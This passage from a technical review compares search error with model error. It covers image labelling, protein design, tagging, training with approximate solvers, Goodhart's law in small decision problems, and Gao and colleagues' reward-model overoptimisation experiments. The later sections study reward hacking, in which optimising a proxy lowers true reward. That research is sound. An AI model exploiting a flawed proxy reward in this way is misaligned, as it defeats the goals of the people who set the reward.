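| Task | Problems | Exact | Best approximate | Optimiser's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
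| Object segmentation | 5 | 88.00% | 88.56% | −0.56 |
| Colour segmentation with inclusions | 10 | 94.96% | 95.06% | −0.10 |
| Scene labelling | 715 | 76.93% | 77.08% | −0.15 |
| Surface labelling, seven classes | 300 | 65.29% | 69.88% | −4.59 |

The small differences deserve little weight, because each comes from picking the most accurate of several solvers after seeing the results. The gap of 4.59 points on surface labelling is harder to dismiss. It comes from a solver that uses loopy belief propagation, which repeatedly passes messages between neighbouring parts to rate their possible labels. This method is exact on networks without loops but only a heuristic on others. A different approximate solver reached a much lower energy than belief propagation but scored 64.74%, slightly below the accuracy of the exact optimum. Poor search therefore doesn't raise accuracy by itself, so the kind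 of mistake must matter. Kappes and colleagues conclude that the surface-labelling energy does not reflect pixel accuracy and could be improved.

On other tasks, exact search helped. In four point-matching problems, the exact solutions had a mean position error of 0.09, against 2.88 for the best solver that failed to reach the optimum. For eight three-dimensional images of neurons, the researchers measured variation of information, which is zero when two ways of dividing an image agree. The exact solutions scored 1.64 and a standard heuristic scored 4.14. A solver that rounded the relaxed solution also scored 1.64, although it proved optimality for only one of the eight images, which suggests that good search was essential on this task but proving optimality made little difference to the result.

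Kappes and colleagues also name the restoration of Chinese characters as a case where exact solutions are better in both energy and quality, but their figures only partly support this. The task is to fill in a blanked-out area of a handwritten character, using learned costs that connect each pixel to 27 others. The solver with the lowest average energy restored 66.24% of the missing pixels correctly, compared with 56.36% for a fast relaxation-based solver. But a version of belief propagation reached 67.15% with a higher energy. The best solver also certified only 56 of the 100 optima, so the comparison isn't fully exact.

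Pletscher and Wulff worked on the same 100 characters, and on 43 of them their solver found a lower energy than the best previously known solutions. Those solutions came from simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that raise the energy. They observed that the annealed characters were more regular than the energy warranted. A search error can therefore make an output look more orderly than the model's optimum.

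Exact solvers also allow two models to be compared without search error. Kappes and colleagues exactly solved two versions of a set of 100 segmentation problems, the more elaborate of which added costs for the angles at which boundaries meet. The variation of information, where lower is better, was 2.54 for the simpler model and 2.66 for the elaborate one. The extra costs, or the weight given to them, therefore made the model worse.

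The researchers point to isolated optima to explain why approximate solvers sometimes beat exact ones. An exact solver returns the labelling with the lowest energy even if all similar labellings have much higher energies. The researchers suggest that approximate solvers tend to miss such outliers and settle among groups of similar labellings that all have fairly low energies.

An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose one isolated labelling has energy 0, and a group of 20 very similar labellings each have energy 1. Each labelling in the group is exp(−1), or about 0.37, times as probable as the isolated one, so the group is about 7.4 times as probable in total. If the model's probabilities are right, the true labelling is much more likely to be in the group, and any member of the group would then get most pixels right. Minimum Bayes risk decoding favours such outputs for the same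 reason. This explanation fits the surface-labelling result, but the study doesn't measure how isolated its optima are, and a model that gives the wrong labels low energies would produce the same accuracy figures.

### Protein structure and design

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each with a side chain that tends to take one of a limited number of shapes. In side-chain prediction, the amino acids are known and the solver looks for the combination of shapes with the lowest energy. In protein design, the solver also chooses the amino acids. Pletscher and Wulff report that in a 2006 benchmark by Yanover and colleagues, the relaxation was tight for all but 30 of 370 prediction problems. General integer programming solved 28 of those 30.

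Design problems have many more options. By adding constraints to the relaxation, Pletscher and Wulff found the optimum for 96 of 97 problems, but the last was still unsolved after seven days. The 96 optima had an average energy of −184.60. Their own approximate method averaged −184.06, which is 0.54 above the optimum, and a fast solver for the basic relaxation averaged −173.55, which is 11.05 above it.

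Many protein designers use simulated annealing instead. The review *Protein Design by Algorithm* (Hallen and Donald, 2018) describes a comparison between a guaranteed solver and the annealing method in Rosetta, a widely used design program. Annealing often missed the optimum by a significant amount, and its error grew with the size of the protein. These errors are differences in energy score, so reducing them gives better proteins only if lower energy means a better protein.

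The review also describes an error that no discrete solver can remove. Most design programs allow each side chain only a few fixed shapes, so two atoms can collide where a small rotation would separate them. A search that allows such rotations often selects a different and more realistic sequence. Adjusting the shapes after a discrete search can't change the sequence.

Micheletti and Maritan, in *A study of energy minimization techniques applied to protein design*, examined model error without any search error. They used simplified proteins on a square grid, with chains of 16 or 25 amino acids. These were short enough for a computer to check every sequence with a given mix of amino acids on every compact shape. A designed sequence is correct if the target shape is its unique lowest-energy shape. The usual shortcut is to minimise the sequence's energy on the target shape without checking whether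 another shape would give it a lower energy.

For a chain of 16 amino acids, eight of them water-repelling, the shortcut worked fairly well. Four sequences had the lowest energy on the target shape, and three of them were correct. With a second set of energies and nine water-repelling amino acids, the shortcut found none of the 190 correct sequences. In another test, the researchers took a correct sequence with an energy of −13.2, fixed two of its amino acids and optimised the rest. The new sequence had a lower energy on the target, −13.5, but an even lower energy, −14.5, on a different shape, so it would fold into that shape instead.

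Search quality also mattered, and it mattered more for longer chains. For a sequence of 16 amino acids to be more likely correct than not, its energy had to be in the lowest 38% of the range covered by correct sequences. The threshold fell to 28% for 25 amino acids and 20% for 36, where the estimate came from a random sample of ten million sequences because there were too many to check them all. An approximate solver that is good enough for short proteins may therefore fail on long ones, even though the optimum is a good design in both cases.

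### Tagging with the Viterbi algorithm

Exact search is much easier when the parts form a chain and each interacts only with its neighbours, as in many models that tag the words of a sentence. The Viterbi algorithm moves from left to right. For each possible tag of the current word, it keeps only the lowest-energy tagging that ends in that tag. Later energy terms depend on earlier tags only through the current one, so no discarded tagging could have led to a lower total energy than the one kept.

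Tu and Gimpel (2019), in *Benchmarking Approximate Inference Methods for Neural Structured Prediction*, used Viterbi to evaluate two approximate solvers, gradient descent and an inference network. Gradient descent starts from random fractions for the tags and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the energy. An inference network is a second neural network trained to output a low-energy tagging in one step. The tasks were to tag parts of speech in tweets, named entities in news, and detailed grammatical categories with 400 labels. The table gives the percentage of correct tags or, for named entities, the F1 score, which combines the share of true entities found with the share of reported entities that are correct.

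| Task | Viterbi | Inference network | Score gap | Gradient descent | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.9 | 91.3 | 2.33 | 90.8 | 0.16 |
| Named entities | 91.6 | 90.8 | 0.19 | 89.8 | 0.18 |
| Grammatical categories | 94.3 | 94.2 | 1.14 | 90.1 | 6.10 |

On named entities, the two approximate solvers had almost equal gaps, but their F1 scores differed by a point. On parts of speech, the inference network had by far the larger gap but was the most accurate of the three methods. The correct tags had higher average energies than Viterbi's output on every task, by 3.55, 0.90 and 3.02 respectively, so a better search could not have recovered them.

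The inference network's advantage over Viterbi on parts of speech could come entirely from training on the correct tags, so it doesn't show that search errors help. Tu and Gimpel trained the network partly on those tags, which gave it information about the true objective that did not come from the energy. They also trained a network of the same type on the correct tags alone, without the energy, and it too scored 91.3. They helped gradient descent in a different way, by choosing its settings for each sentence to give the highest accuracy, but it still lagged far behind on grammatical categories.

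The researchers also used a simpler version of the tagger to check where search errors occurred. The inference network's score gap tended to be larger on sentences with unusual wording (rank correlation 0.28). The correlation was only 0.12 for gradient descent, which searches afresh for every sentence. An optimiser that learns from examples may therefore be least reliable on inputs unlike those it has seen.

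### When training adapts to the solver

All these comparisons treat the energy as fixed while the solver changes. But many training methods run a solver at every step to find the model's current best output, then adjust the energy if that output is wrong, so an approximate solver's mistakes affect the learned energy. If an exact solver later makes the predictions, a poor result may only mean that the energy was fitted to a different solver.

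Kulesza and Pereira give an extreme example with four connected parts, two of type A and two of type B. All four should take the same label, either +1 or −1. If α and β are the preferences of types A and B for +1, the exact solver returns the sign of α + β. Loopy belief propagation returns the sign of α + 1.089β, which gives slightly too much weight to type B. With α = 1 and β = −0.95, the exact answer is +1, but belief propagation returns −1.

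The researchers then construct two training examples in which the label preferences depend on a pair of learned weights. With the weights (−1, 1), the exact solver labels both examples correctly and belief propagation gets both wrong. With the weights (1, −1), the results are reversed. Replacing the solver after training can therefore change a model from labelling both examples correctly to getting both wrong, or the reverse.

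Training can also fail to find weights that work with its solver. The perceptron, a simple learning rule, raises the weights of features in the correct labelling and lowers those of features in the solver's wrong one. With belief propagation in this example, each pass through the data changes the weights by (−0.05, 0.05), directly away from (1, −1). The model never learns to predict correctly with belief propagation, but an exact solver would label both examples correctly after any number of complete passes. A test that changed only the solver would make the whole failure look like search error, although weights that work with the original solver exist.

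Kulesza and Pereira use the three-region network to show that the choice of solver can make even a simple task impossible to learn. The task is to match the pair with the largest observed feature, and the three inputs have the features (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4). An exact solver with equal weights gets all three right. No positive weights work for the relaxation, because any weights that rank the pairs correctly on all three inputs are so nearly equal that splitting every region in half always scores better.

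Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, measured the effect on six datasets in which an item can have several labels. They trained a model with each solver and made predictions from each model with every solver. No dataset had more than 14 labels, so they could find the exact optimum by checking every combination. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels on Mediamill, a multimedia dataset. Greedy search changes one label at a time.

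| Solver used in training | Greedy prediction | Exact prediction | Relaxed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.39 | 24.92 | 27.05 |
| Exact | 19.07 | 18.75 | 36.83 |
| Relaxation | 18.50 | 18.21 | 18.29 |

On one of the six datasets, switching the greedily trained model from greedy to exact prediction raised its error by 1.53 percentage points. On the other five, the switch made almost no difference and never lowered the error. For models trained with exact search, exact prediction was at least as good as greedy prediction on all six datasets, and on one it lowered the error from 23.38% to 20.23%.

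Models trained with the relaxation did about equally well with every solver. During training, fractional labels count as partly wrong, so the model learns an objective that disfavours them. On Mediamill, the relaxation left 65.58% of labels undecided for the model trained with exact inference, but 1.30% for the one trained with the relaxation. Training can therefore make a relaxation tight, and an easy benchmark doesn't prove that the underlying task is easy. Kappes and colleagues raise a similar concern about one of their segmentation sets, where a relaxation performed very well on energies learned with that same relaxation.

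A fair test of exact search requires retraining the model. Replacing the greedy solver with an exact one in both training and prediction lowered the error on Mediamill by about a fifth, from 23.39% to 18.75%, and also lowered it on four of the other five datasets. Changing only the prediction solver would have made exact search look harmful on Mediamill.

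## Small decision problems solved exactly under a wrong reward

A robot makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next, so its designers optimise a policy instead of a single output, as they would for a translation system or an image labeller. If the problem is small, a computer can find the best policy for any reward almost exactly. Researchers can then choose a true reward, distort it to make a proxy, and measure how much true reward the proxy's best policy loses.

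The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the reward for each action in each state. It also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return J(π) weights a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ.

### Value iteration

Value iteration finds the best policy by working out how much each state is worth. It starts with a guess, often zero everywhere, and repeatedly updates every state s:

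V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

The bracket is the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. Suppose a corridor ends in a goal, entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The first sweep gives the square next to the goal a value of 1, the second gives the next square 0.9, and the third gives the one after that 0.81. When the values stop changing, the best policy takes the action with the largest bracket in each state.

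Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If a sweep changes no value by more than ε, the remaining error is at most εγ/(1 − γ). *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) sets ε to 0.001, which guarantees an error of at most 0.001 when γ is 0.5 and 0.1 when γ is 0.99. Returns can reach tens of units when γ is 0.99, so the optimiser error is still small and almost any large loss must come from the proxy.

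### How often more optimisation hurts

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues tested it on four types of problem. In gridworlds, an agent moves around a square grid of up to 14 by 14 cells. In cliff worlds, it may slip over an edge on its way to the goal. Random problems have up to 512 states with randomly drawn transitions, and tree-shaped problems branch in two at every step.

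For each problem, the researchers drew two random rewards, R₀ and R₁, and set a random share of their entries to zero. R₀ was the true reward. The proxies were ten mixtures, (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, which moved from R₀ towards the unrelated R₁ as t grew. The researchers measured the distance between two rewards as an angle, after removing any difference that no policy could affect. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

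To vary how hard they optimised, they added a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. A large α gives nearly random behaviour, and as α approaches zero the policy approaches the proxy's optimum. They called e^(−α) the optimisation pressure and tested 27 levels of it, from 0.01 to 0.99. They repeated the experiment with a simpler rule, Boltzmann rationality. It solves the problem without the bonus, then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the bracketed expression from value iteration.

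With the entropy bonus, every policy on the resulting curve is exactly optimal for its own objective, up to the tolerance. So if the true return rises and then falls as α shrinks, unstable training or an unlucky starting point can't be the cause.

The main measure is the normalised drop height, which is the highest true return anywhere on the curve minus the true return at full optimisation pressure. In the conference version of the paper, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) rescale returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% had a drop greater than zero.

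That share depends on the mixture of problems and on how far the proxies were from the true reward, and it counts drops of any size. In follow-up sets of random problems that varied the number of states, the discount factor or the share of zero rewards, the average drop, including runs without one, stayed below 0.03. Some of the smallest drops may be rounding errors from value iteration. But the pressure stopped at 0.99, so the experiment could miss a drop that comes only at the very end.

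Drops were larger for proxies further from the true reward, but the correlation was modest (0.29). The number of states made no detectable difference, and the number of actions made a tiny one. Drops were slightly smaller for agents with a low discount factor.

The drop height measures how much an optimiser could gain by stopping at the best point on the curve. This differs from the model error, which is the distance from the true optimum to the proxy's optimum. A curve that rises all the way can still end far below the best possible return, so not all of the other 80.7% of data points show a harmless proxy.

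### A two-state example

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the effect with a randomly generated problem of two states and two actions. The following invented example is the same size but uses rounder numbers. Each hour, a shop robot has either a new delivery or a quiet shop, with equal probability regardless of its earlier actions. After a delivery it can unpack or wait, and in a quiet hour it can polish the floor or wait. The true reward is 2 for unpacking and −1 for polishing, because customers slip on the polished floor. The proxy reward is 3 for unpacking and 1 for polishing. Waiting earns 0 under both rewards.

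The robot's choices don't affect which hours come next, so the exact solution is short. With an entropy weight of α, the robot unpacks with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3/α)) and polishes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/α)). The table gives returns on the scale from 0 to 1.

| α | Unpacks | Polishes | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 73% | 58% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
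| 0.88 | 97% | 76% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 97% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 |

At first the robot mainly learns to unpack, because the proxy rewards unpacking most, and this also raises the true return. Once it unpacks nearly every delivery, the only way to raise the proxy further is to polish more often. The true return peaks at 0.73 and ends at 0.67.

If the proxy objective is the reward alone, the model error is 0.33, since the best policy, which unpacks and never polishes, scores 1. Stopping at α = 0.88 then makes the optimiser error −0.06. If the proxy objective is the reward plus the entropy bonus, the same policy is an exact optimum, so the optimiser error is zero and the model error is 0.27.

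A worse proxy can cause no drop in true return. If the proxy gave a reward of 1 for each task, the robot would learn both at the same rate, and its true return would rise steadily from 0.50 to 0.67. The model error would again be 0.33, although this proxy is at an angle of 72° to the true reward and the original is at 45°.

### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. For each state and action, they add up the discounted probability that the policy takes that action in that state:

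η(s,a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These visit frequencies, η(s,a), represent a policy as a point with one coordinate for each state–action pair. The policy's return is the sum of η(s,a) · R(s,a) over all pairs, so the reward defines a direction, and the return depends on how far the point lies along it. The points of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. The best policies are the points furthest in the reward's direction, and they always include at least one corner.

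For the shop robot, the polytope is a square whose sides measure how often it unpacks and how often it polishes. A policy of acting at random lies at the centre. From there, an optimiser that always takes the steepest route first moves in the proxy's direction, adding three units of unpacking for each unit of polishing. Until it reaches an edge, following any proxy at less than 90° to the true reward raises the true return. The robot reaches the edge when it unpacks every delivery and polishes in 67% of quiet hours, with a true return of 0.78. It can then only move along the edge towards more polishing, which lowers its true return to 0.67.

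In larger problems the steepest route meets many faces and turns at each one. With each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance and the route points further from the proxy's own direction. The true return is therefore more likely to fall as optimisation continues. Most training algorithms don't follow the steepest route exactly, but Karwowski and colleagues expect them to follow it roughly.

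The geometry also shows why a small change in the proxy can have a large effect. Suppose the proxy moves gradually from the robot's true reward, 2 and −1, to the distorted one, 3 and 1. For the first half of this change, polishing still has a negative score, so the best policy stays at the correct corner and the model error is zero. At the halfway point, when the proxy is only 27° from the true reward, the score for polishing passes zero, the best policy moves to another corner, and the model error jumps to 0.33. Just after the jump, the drop along the steepest route is about 0.17, compared with 0.11 for the final proxy, so although a smaller angle is safer on average, it is not safer in every problem.

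### Stopping early with a guarantee

If the designer knows that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, Karwowski and colleagues can say exactly when another step might do harm. Take any two policies, A and B, and write J₁ for the return under the proxy R₁. Some reward within θ of the proxy ranks A above B if and only if

[J₁(B) − J₁(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖.

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance in the polytope. On the right, ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy after removing the part that no policy can affect. Optimisation stops at the first step whose gain falls below the threshold. No earlier step lowered the return under any reward within the angle, so the true return can't have fallen.

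For the shop robot, θ is 45°, so the threshold is 0.71 times the length of the proxy. Moving from the centre to the edge gains 1.00 times that length per unit of distance, but moving along the edge gains only 0.32 times, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the robot at the edge, with a true return of 0.78 instead of 0.67.

Now suppose that unpacking is truly worth 1 and polishing 2. This reward is also at 45° to the proxy, but on the other side, so the rule stops the robot at the same point. The true return there is again 0.78, but further optimisation would have raised it to 1. The proxy and the angle are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on them could distinguish the two. The stopping point is the best compromise, because polishing more or less often would lower the return under one of the two rewards.

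The guarantee depends on θ being a true upper bound on the angle. If the real angle is larger, the policy's true reward can fall as much as it would without the rule. For the chosen policy to be the best stopping point in the worst case, the optimiser's gain per unit of distance must also keep shrinking, as it does on the steepest route. With another optimiser, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents a fall in true reward.

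The early-stopping rule removed every drop in the experiments but gave up considerable true reward. The average loss was about 10% on random problems, 20% on trees, 30% on ordinary gridworlds and 44% on cliff worlds. Losses varied widely between runs. The median loss on random problems was only about 0.1%, but the worst runs of every type lost nearly all the true reward. In some other runs, stopping early increased it. Among runs with a drop, a line the researchers fitted to the results implies that stopping early increases true reward on average only when the drop exceeds about 0.21. Drops that large were unusual, so the rule makes most sense where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

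Karwowski and colleagues also outline a less wasteful use of the theorem. When the gain reaches the threshold, the designer could gather more information about the true reward, correct the proxy to reduce the angle θ, and continue optimising. If the corrections reduce θ to zero in the limit, the procedure ends at the true optimum.

### Exact planning with a learned model of the world

The experiments so far use a wrong reward and known transitions. Planning researchers have also studied the opposite case, in which people specify the reward and a neural network learns how the world responds to actions. The proxy objective is then the total reward the network predicts for a plan, and the true objective is the reward the plan earns when carried out. The search can again be exact. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (Wu, Say and Sanner, 2019) describes a planner,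 HD-MILP-Plan, that translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The translation works because the network consists of rectified linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The planner represents the output p with a switch z, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

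p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ Mz, p ≤ x + M(1 − z).

If x is 3, setting z to 0 would require p to be at most 0 and at least 3, so z must be 1 and p must be 3. If x is −2, setting z to 1 would require p to be at most −2 and at least 0, so z must be 0 and p must be 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the network exactly. The planner makes one copy of them for each time step, feeds each copy's predicted state into the next, and uses a branch-and-bound solver to find the actions with the highest total reward.

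Wu and colleagues compared it with TF-Plan, which improves a plan by following the gradient of the predicted reward but is not guaranteed to find the optimum. Both planners chose new actions after each observation from a simulator. One task was to control the flow of water between reservoirs, with a small penalty for missing a target level and a much larger one for leaving the safe range.

With four reservoirs, the gradient planner earned more reward than the exact planner. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the learned network. The exact planner spread water among several reservoirs to gain a little more reward, and the real levels crossed the safety limits. This resembles the translation results, in which a weaker search avoided a bad optimum. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because the gradient planner also ignored some constraints on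 later actions. The researchers compared the rewards the two planners earned in the simulator, but did not compare predicted rewards with earned ones, so the result shows the direction of the model's effect but not its size.

The exact planner did better than the gradient planner on a harder problem with ten reservoirs. But on the largest navigation task, it sometimes found no workable plan in time and did nothing, which is a search failure.

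*Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (Say and Sanner, 2018) checks exact plans against the real problem more directly. It uses learned networks that a solver for logical formulas can handle, because their weights and unit outputs are all +1 or −1. The solver found a plan that worked according to the learned network on all 27 planning problems, and it proved 25 of these plans optimal. In a simulator of the true problem, 20 of those 25 plans worked and 5 broke the problem's rules or missed the goal.

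They then forbade each failed sequence of actions and ran the solver again, without retraining the network. One or two of these corrections repaired three of the five, but the other two still had no valid plan after an hour. The solver had also run out of time on two other problems before proving an optimum, so 23 of the 27 were solved.

The failures were more common than the networks' test errors might suggest. In one game, an agent must fetch a key and leave a room while an enemy chases it, and the network must learn how the enemy moves. The network's test error was about 0.65%. If errors occurred at random with that probability at each step, about 6% of ten-step plans would contain one, but the first plan failed on two of the six versions of the game. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, so the excess could be chance. It could also arise because the optimiser selects plans that score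 well due to a prediction error. The training data came from random exploration, so deliberate plans may also lead to situations that are rare in that data.

### Obstacles to using these methods on large models

Value iteration requires the value of every state and the probability of every transition. The largest random problems had 512 states, whereas a language model's state is the whole text so far, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The stopping rule also requires visit frequencies and a bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from sample runs, which may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. They suggest estimating the angle from the learning method or from expert judgements of the true reward.

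The size of a mixed-integer planning problem grows with the number of network units as well as the number of steps. Say, Sanner and Thiébaux (2019), in *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models*, tested networks with one or two layers of 32 units. They solved a three-reservoir problem with 500 steps and 16,000 switches in 33 seconds, but the solver found no plan in 6,000 seconds for a navigation problem with only 100 steps and 6,400 switches. For a problem of heating a six-room building, the solver proved that its best plan was within about 0.1% of the highest possible predicted reward, though it could not prove the plan optimal. Such a bound would rule out a large score gap, but this method is far from able to handle networks the size of a language model.

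The 19.3% figure doesn't carry over either. Karwowski and colleagues made their proxies by mixing random rewards, while a reward model is trained on human comparisons and may be least accurate on outputs unlike its training data. Their policies could also set the action in each state independently, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so changing its behaviour in one can change it in others. The network may be unable to reach the corner of the polytope where the proxy reward is highest, and training may take a very different route through the polytope.

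The link between return and visit frequencies doesn't depend on the size of the problem. True reward also rises and then falls when language models are optimised against a reward model. The small problems prove that this can happen even when the optimiser makes no mistakes, but not that reward error alone is the cause in any particular language model, where the exact optimum of the reward is unknown.

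## One reward model, two optimisers: the over-optimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues

Nobody can compute which possible response a reward model would score highest. The exact search used in translation doesn't work here, because adding a sentence can raise or lower a response's score. Researchers can still keep the reward model fixed, optimise against it in two ways and compare the results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with PPO and best-of-n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure over-optimisation, in which further optimisation against the reward model lowers the true objective.

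### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the true objective would normally take many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They call it the gold reward model and treat its scores as the true objective.

A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n. PPO ran without a KL penalty except in one separate experiment.

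Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy scored zero on average. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one and rescaled each proxy's scores to calibrate the confidence of its preferences.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also rates the pothole answer above the correct answer, a sponge, so its scores count as the truth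 only because the experiment defines them that way.

### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two optimisers and depend on the proxy. Both formulas describe a rise followed by a fall. The researchers chose them by trying several forms on the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning must fail very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. A version without this defect made worse predictions at large distances.

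The researchers chose the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Best-of-n has a simple formula for its KL divergence. Rank all responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below the chosen one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

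KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound for real text. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) adds that the bound is nearly exact because any particular response is so improbable.

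Each law peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (A chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1). Best-of-n loses all its gains at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak's KL, and reinforcement learning loses them at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

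The table uses invented constants, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.45 and b = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward, 1.00, at a distance of 4 nats. Reinforcement learning reaches its highest, 1.11, at about 55 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 10²⁴ samples to reach that distance.

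Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the early rise. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at divergence K gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 in gold reward, for any positive number t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Even a perfect reward model therefore can't raise the average gold reward faster than in proportion to d. The bound doesn't explain the later fall, which depends on the proxy's errors.

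### Comparing the optimisers

In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak.

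Much of the contrast at equal KL therefore comes from how each method increases KL. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the starting policy. PPO changes the policy step by step, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes, such as a new habit of phrasing, may add KL without affecting either reward. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL. The researchers conclude that KL is a useful measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare methods.

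The problem is clear in the best-of-n formula, which doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. Picking the best of 1,000 responses by random scores also moves the policy 5.9 nats, with no expected gain in gold reward.

Differences in PPO's KL divergence between studies may partly reflect how researchers estimated it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated much of the 2022 study with open models. They estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio of the trained and original policies' probabilities, because the plain average log-ratio is noisy and can come out negative. The two estimates agree when the policy changes little, but not when it changes a lot. Suppose the trained policy produces only responses that originally had a combined probability of one in 1,000, and makes each 1,000 times as likely. The true divergence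 is 6.9 nats, but the squared estimate, applied to whole responses, gives 23.9.

Aouad and colleagues removed policy training from the comparison. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and applied two methods to the same pool: best-of-n, and a reweighting in which each response's weight grows exponentially with its proxy score. The reweighting approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The same formula for how peak gold reward depends on the amount of preference data fitted both methods almost equally well. This suggests that the contrast in the 2022 curves comes from how PPO trains a policy rather than from KL-penalised reinforcement learning itself. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't run PPO and because reweighting 8,192 responses can't move the distribution more than about 9 nats from where it started.

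### The KL penalty and the size of the policy

Two further experiments changed the optimisation while keeping the gold model fixed. In the first, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths to PPO. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, and in that sense made the optimiser more efficient. It didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL, and it had much the same effect as stopping early. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but these results don't support that. The researchers warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings that control training), most of which they left at their defaults.

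In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a strong enough penalty stopped the gold reward from falling, but the final policy was considerably worse than the best one they obtained by other means. This is compatible with the early-stopping account, because a penalty can also stop the policy well before its gold reward peaks.

The second experiment compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. In this setting the larger policy didn't find the proxy's flaws sooner or act as a stronger optimiser, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

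### What the proxy–gold gap mixes together

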